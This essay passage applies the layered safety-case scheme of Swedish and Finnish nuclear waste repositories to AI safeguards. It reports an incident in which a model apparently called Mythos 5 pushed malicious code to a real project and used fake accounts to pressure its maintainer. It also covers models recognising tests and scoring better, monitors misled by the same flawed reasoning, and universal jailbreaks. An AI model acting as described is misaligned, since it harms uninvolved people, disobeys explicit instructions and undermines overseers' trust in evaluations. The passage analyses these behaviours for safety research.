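### Leaving room for decay

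SKB and Posiva require more of a barrier at installation than it needs in the long run. A developer could treat the cost of restoring filtered knowledge in the same way. If that cost has to stay above *C* for *T* years, and cheaper computing and better methods halve it every *h* years, then at release it must be at least

C · 2^(T/h)

As an example with invented figures, suppose the cost needs to stay above $1 million for five years but halves every year. It would have to be $32 million at release, which is 320,000 times the $100 estimated for the filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues.

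The formula also assumes a smooth decline. Clay erodes over thousands of years, but a newly published method could cut the cost to a tenth in an afternoon. The developer could not then add more filtering to copies already in circulation.

OECD NEA's *Considering Timescales in the Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2020) describes how the hazard of the waste falls with time while the uncertainties grow. A released model keeps its abilities, but the danger it poses may also fall, because people may repair the software it could attack and better models will probably replace it within a few years. A safeguard that lasted ten years might therefore be enough, which is a much easier target for a developer than a million years.

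### What does a good test score mean?

A copper shell is equally thick whether or not anyone measures it. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

AISI faced this problem after its July 2026 incident. During a hacking exercise with open internet access, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

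In the simulated exercises that followed, Anthropic's newer models did much better, with rates of 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 noted in its written reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had improved or had learned to recognise the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

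Recognizing that a situation is fabricated can raise a model's score as well as lower it. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so its rate of 32 percent may overstate how often it would do the same to real people.

GPT-5.5, the second model with a rate of zero, mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped short of an attack. It might attack more often where attacking was easier, so a criterion of "no attempts" would have accepted it partly because it was not skilled enough.

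Asking a model about its intentions gives an even worse indicator. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with up to 16 additions to the model's notes, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 correctly answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm, but it still attacked in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

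One remedy is to state the conditions under which a result counts, as SKB does with its 0 °C limit for rock slips. A developer could count only the runs in which the model shows no sign of recognising a test, but this condition would be hard to verify. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified the exercise as a test of alignment 45 percent of the time.

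Averages can hide inconsistent answers even without recognition. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if a model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try, those five averaged 85.8 percent.

The questions have nothing to do with safeguards, but the arithmetic is worse for a safeguard, because a misuser can keep trying. If a classifier stops 97 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is

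0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

A criterion for an AI safeguard should therefore apply to the kind of request the safeguard handles worst, just as SKB's limits against advection apply to every part of the buffer.

### One weakness behind several layers

Suppose that two layers each miss 5 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Now suppose that 1 percent of attacks beat both layers for the same reason, and that the other failures are independent. Together the layers then miss about

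0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 ≈ 1.2 percent

which is almost five times as much, although each layer on its own looks as good as before.

Mythos 5 shows how layers could share a weakness. It often justified its attacks by concluding, on poor grounds, that its target was part of the simulation. It once inferred that a maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may be misled by the same argument. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident at the company for this reason. The same bad reasoning can therefore defeat both alignment training and monitoring, just as the loss of clay impairs several functions of the buffer.

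The damage can also spread more widely than in a repository, where one failed canister does not open the others. A jailbreak that works on any request works in every conversation. Tse and colleagues describe the same problem for released weights, where many products may inherit a flaw from one model and nobody can make the products' owners install a correction.

### Opponents, new versions and operators

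A misuser looks for the weakest part of a safeguard and tells others about it, whereas sulphide does not seek out the thinnest part of the buffer. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A red team can imitate such opponents for a while, but its result reflects the people and tools available that month, so the criterion needs a date.

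Models also change quickly, with new versions often coming only months apart. Each new version is a change comparable to Posiva's switch to a different clay. The functions in the tables would stay the same, but the developer would have to repeat most of the measurements. It would also have to take them the same way each time, since AISI has found that a model's measured ability changes when it is given more computing power during a test.

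The barriers of KBS-3 are also passive, but most of the layers are not, because a served model depends on people every day. AISI's *Incident Report* recounts that its security team discovered the July incident by noticing unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. A safety case for a served model would therefore need indicators for its staff, such as the number of alarms each reviewer handles and the slowest response time at night. SKB sets no such criteria for the period after closure, so developers would do better to borrow them from nuclear power plants or air traffic control.

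Filtering is the only layer in the tables that works passively, like the clay in KBS-3, but an outsider can undo it for little money, at least in small models.

### The case for borrowing the scheme

The most useful part of KBS-3 is writing down what each layer is for, and none of these differences affects that. A developer that lists its safety functions can see which ones have no evidence and map how they depend on each other. For example, a halt depends on a human decision, which depends on an alarm from a monitor, which may depend on honest reasoning by the model. Anyone who sees that chain will hesitate to count it as four separate protections.

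The scheme also works when many indicators have no numerical limit, as in SR-Site. Writing "low" and explaining why a numerical limit would not be meaningful is more honest than inventing one.

The KBS-3 rule for missed criteria may suit AI especially well. If missing a limit leads to more analysis rather than automatic withdrawal of the model, a company is freer to set a strict limit and learn from missing it.

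Sceptics can reply that SKB had years for its analysis and a regulator with a risk limit to check it. An AI company may have a popular product, a competitor about to overtake it and nobody outside with the power to reject its explanation. This objection is serious, but a default such as restricting access until an independent reviewer accepts the analysis would partly answer it. SKB similarly has to wait for SSM's approval. No such default is available once weights are released, so the rule can work only before release.

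### The case against it

The main objection is that a criterion is meaningful only if a causal model supports it. SKB can set a limit of 45 MPa because its engineers can calculate how the canister behaves under that pressure. Maiwald and colleagues state that their scores are proxies and that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk. Some scores do not measure what their names suggest. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on a widely used test of dangerous biological knowledge, where random guessing among four answers would score 25 percent. They had to remove the easily guessed questions before using the test.

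A number may be useful as a warning long before it can serve as proof. If a new version resists the same red team for half as long as the old one, something has probably gone wrong, even if the exact risk is unknown. But this justifies a much weaker claim than "if the criterion is met, the function is maintained". Until someone can support that stronger claim, a developer should call a limit on such a number a "warning level" and keep the word "criterion" for cases like internet contact during training.

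Physics reduces this difficulty but does not remove it. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Final thoughts* (2025) describes a tension in repository research between the science of processes near the waste and calculations for the whole system. Some analysts have concluded from such calculations that the durability of the waste hardly matters. If people can rely on calculations at the expense of understanding in a field where scientists know the processes well, they could do so more easily in AI.

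A second objection is that an indicator may become a target. A company that has to get below 1 percent on a test can train the model until it does, and may end up with a model that does well on that test but no better elsewhere. SKB also aims for its limits when it presses a block of clay, but the clay's density determines its swelling pressure whether or not SKB was aiming for that density. There is no guarantee that a model's score will still indicate how it behaves outside the test once the company has trained for that score.

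Independent testers can reduce the problem by keeping their exercises secret, replacing them often and basing them on real incidents. These measures work fairly well against deliberate tuning, but less well against a model that recognises tests in general, because it may recognise the new exercises too. Developers should therefore rely more on indicators that do not depend on the model's cooperation, such as whether a blocked connection stays blocked when the model tries hard to use it.

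People might also take a full table to mean that the argument is finished. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on decades of practice in other industries, describes a safety case as a structure for thinking about a system, which should lead to a defensible argument from development until after deployment. Like SKB, an AI developer would have to say that its criteria do not settle whether the system is safe, and explain what else it relies on.
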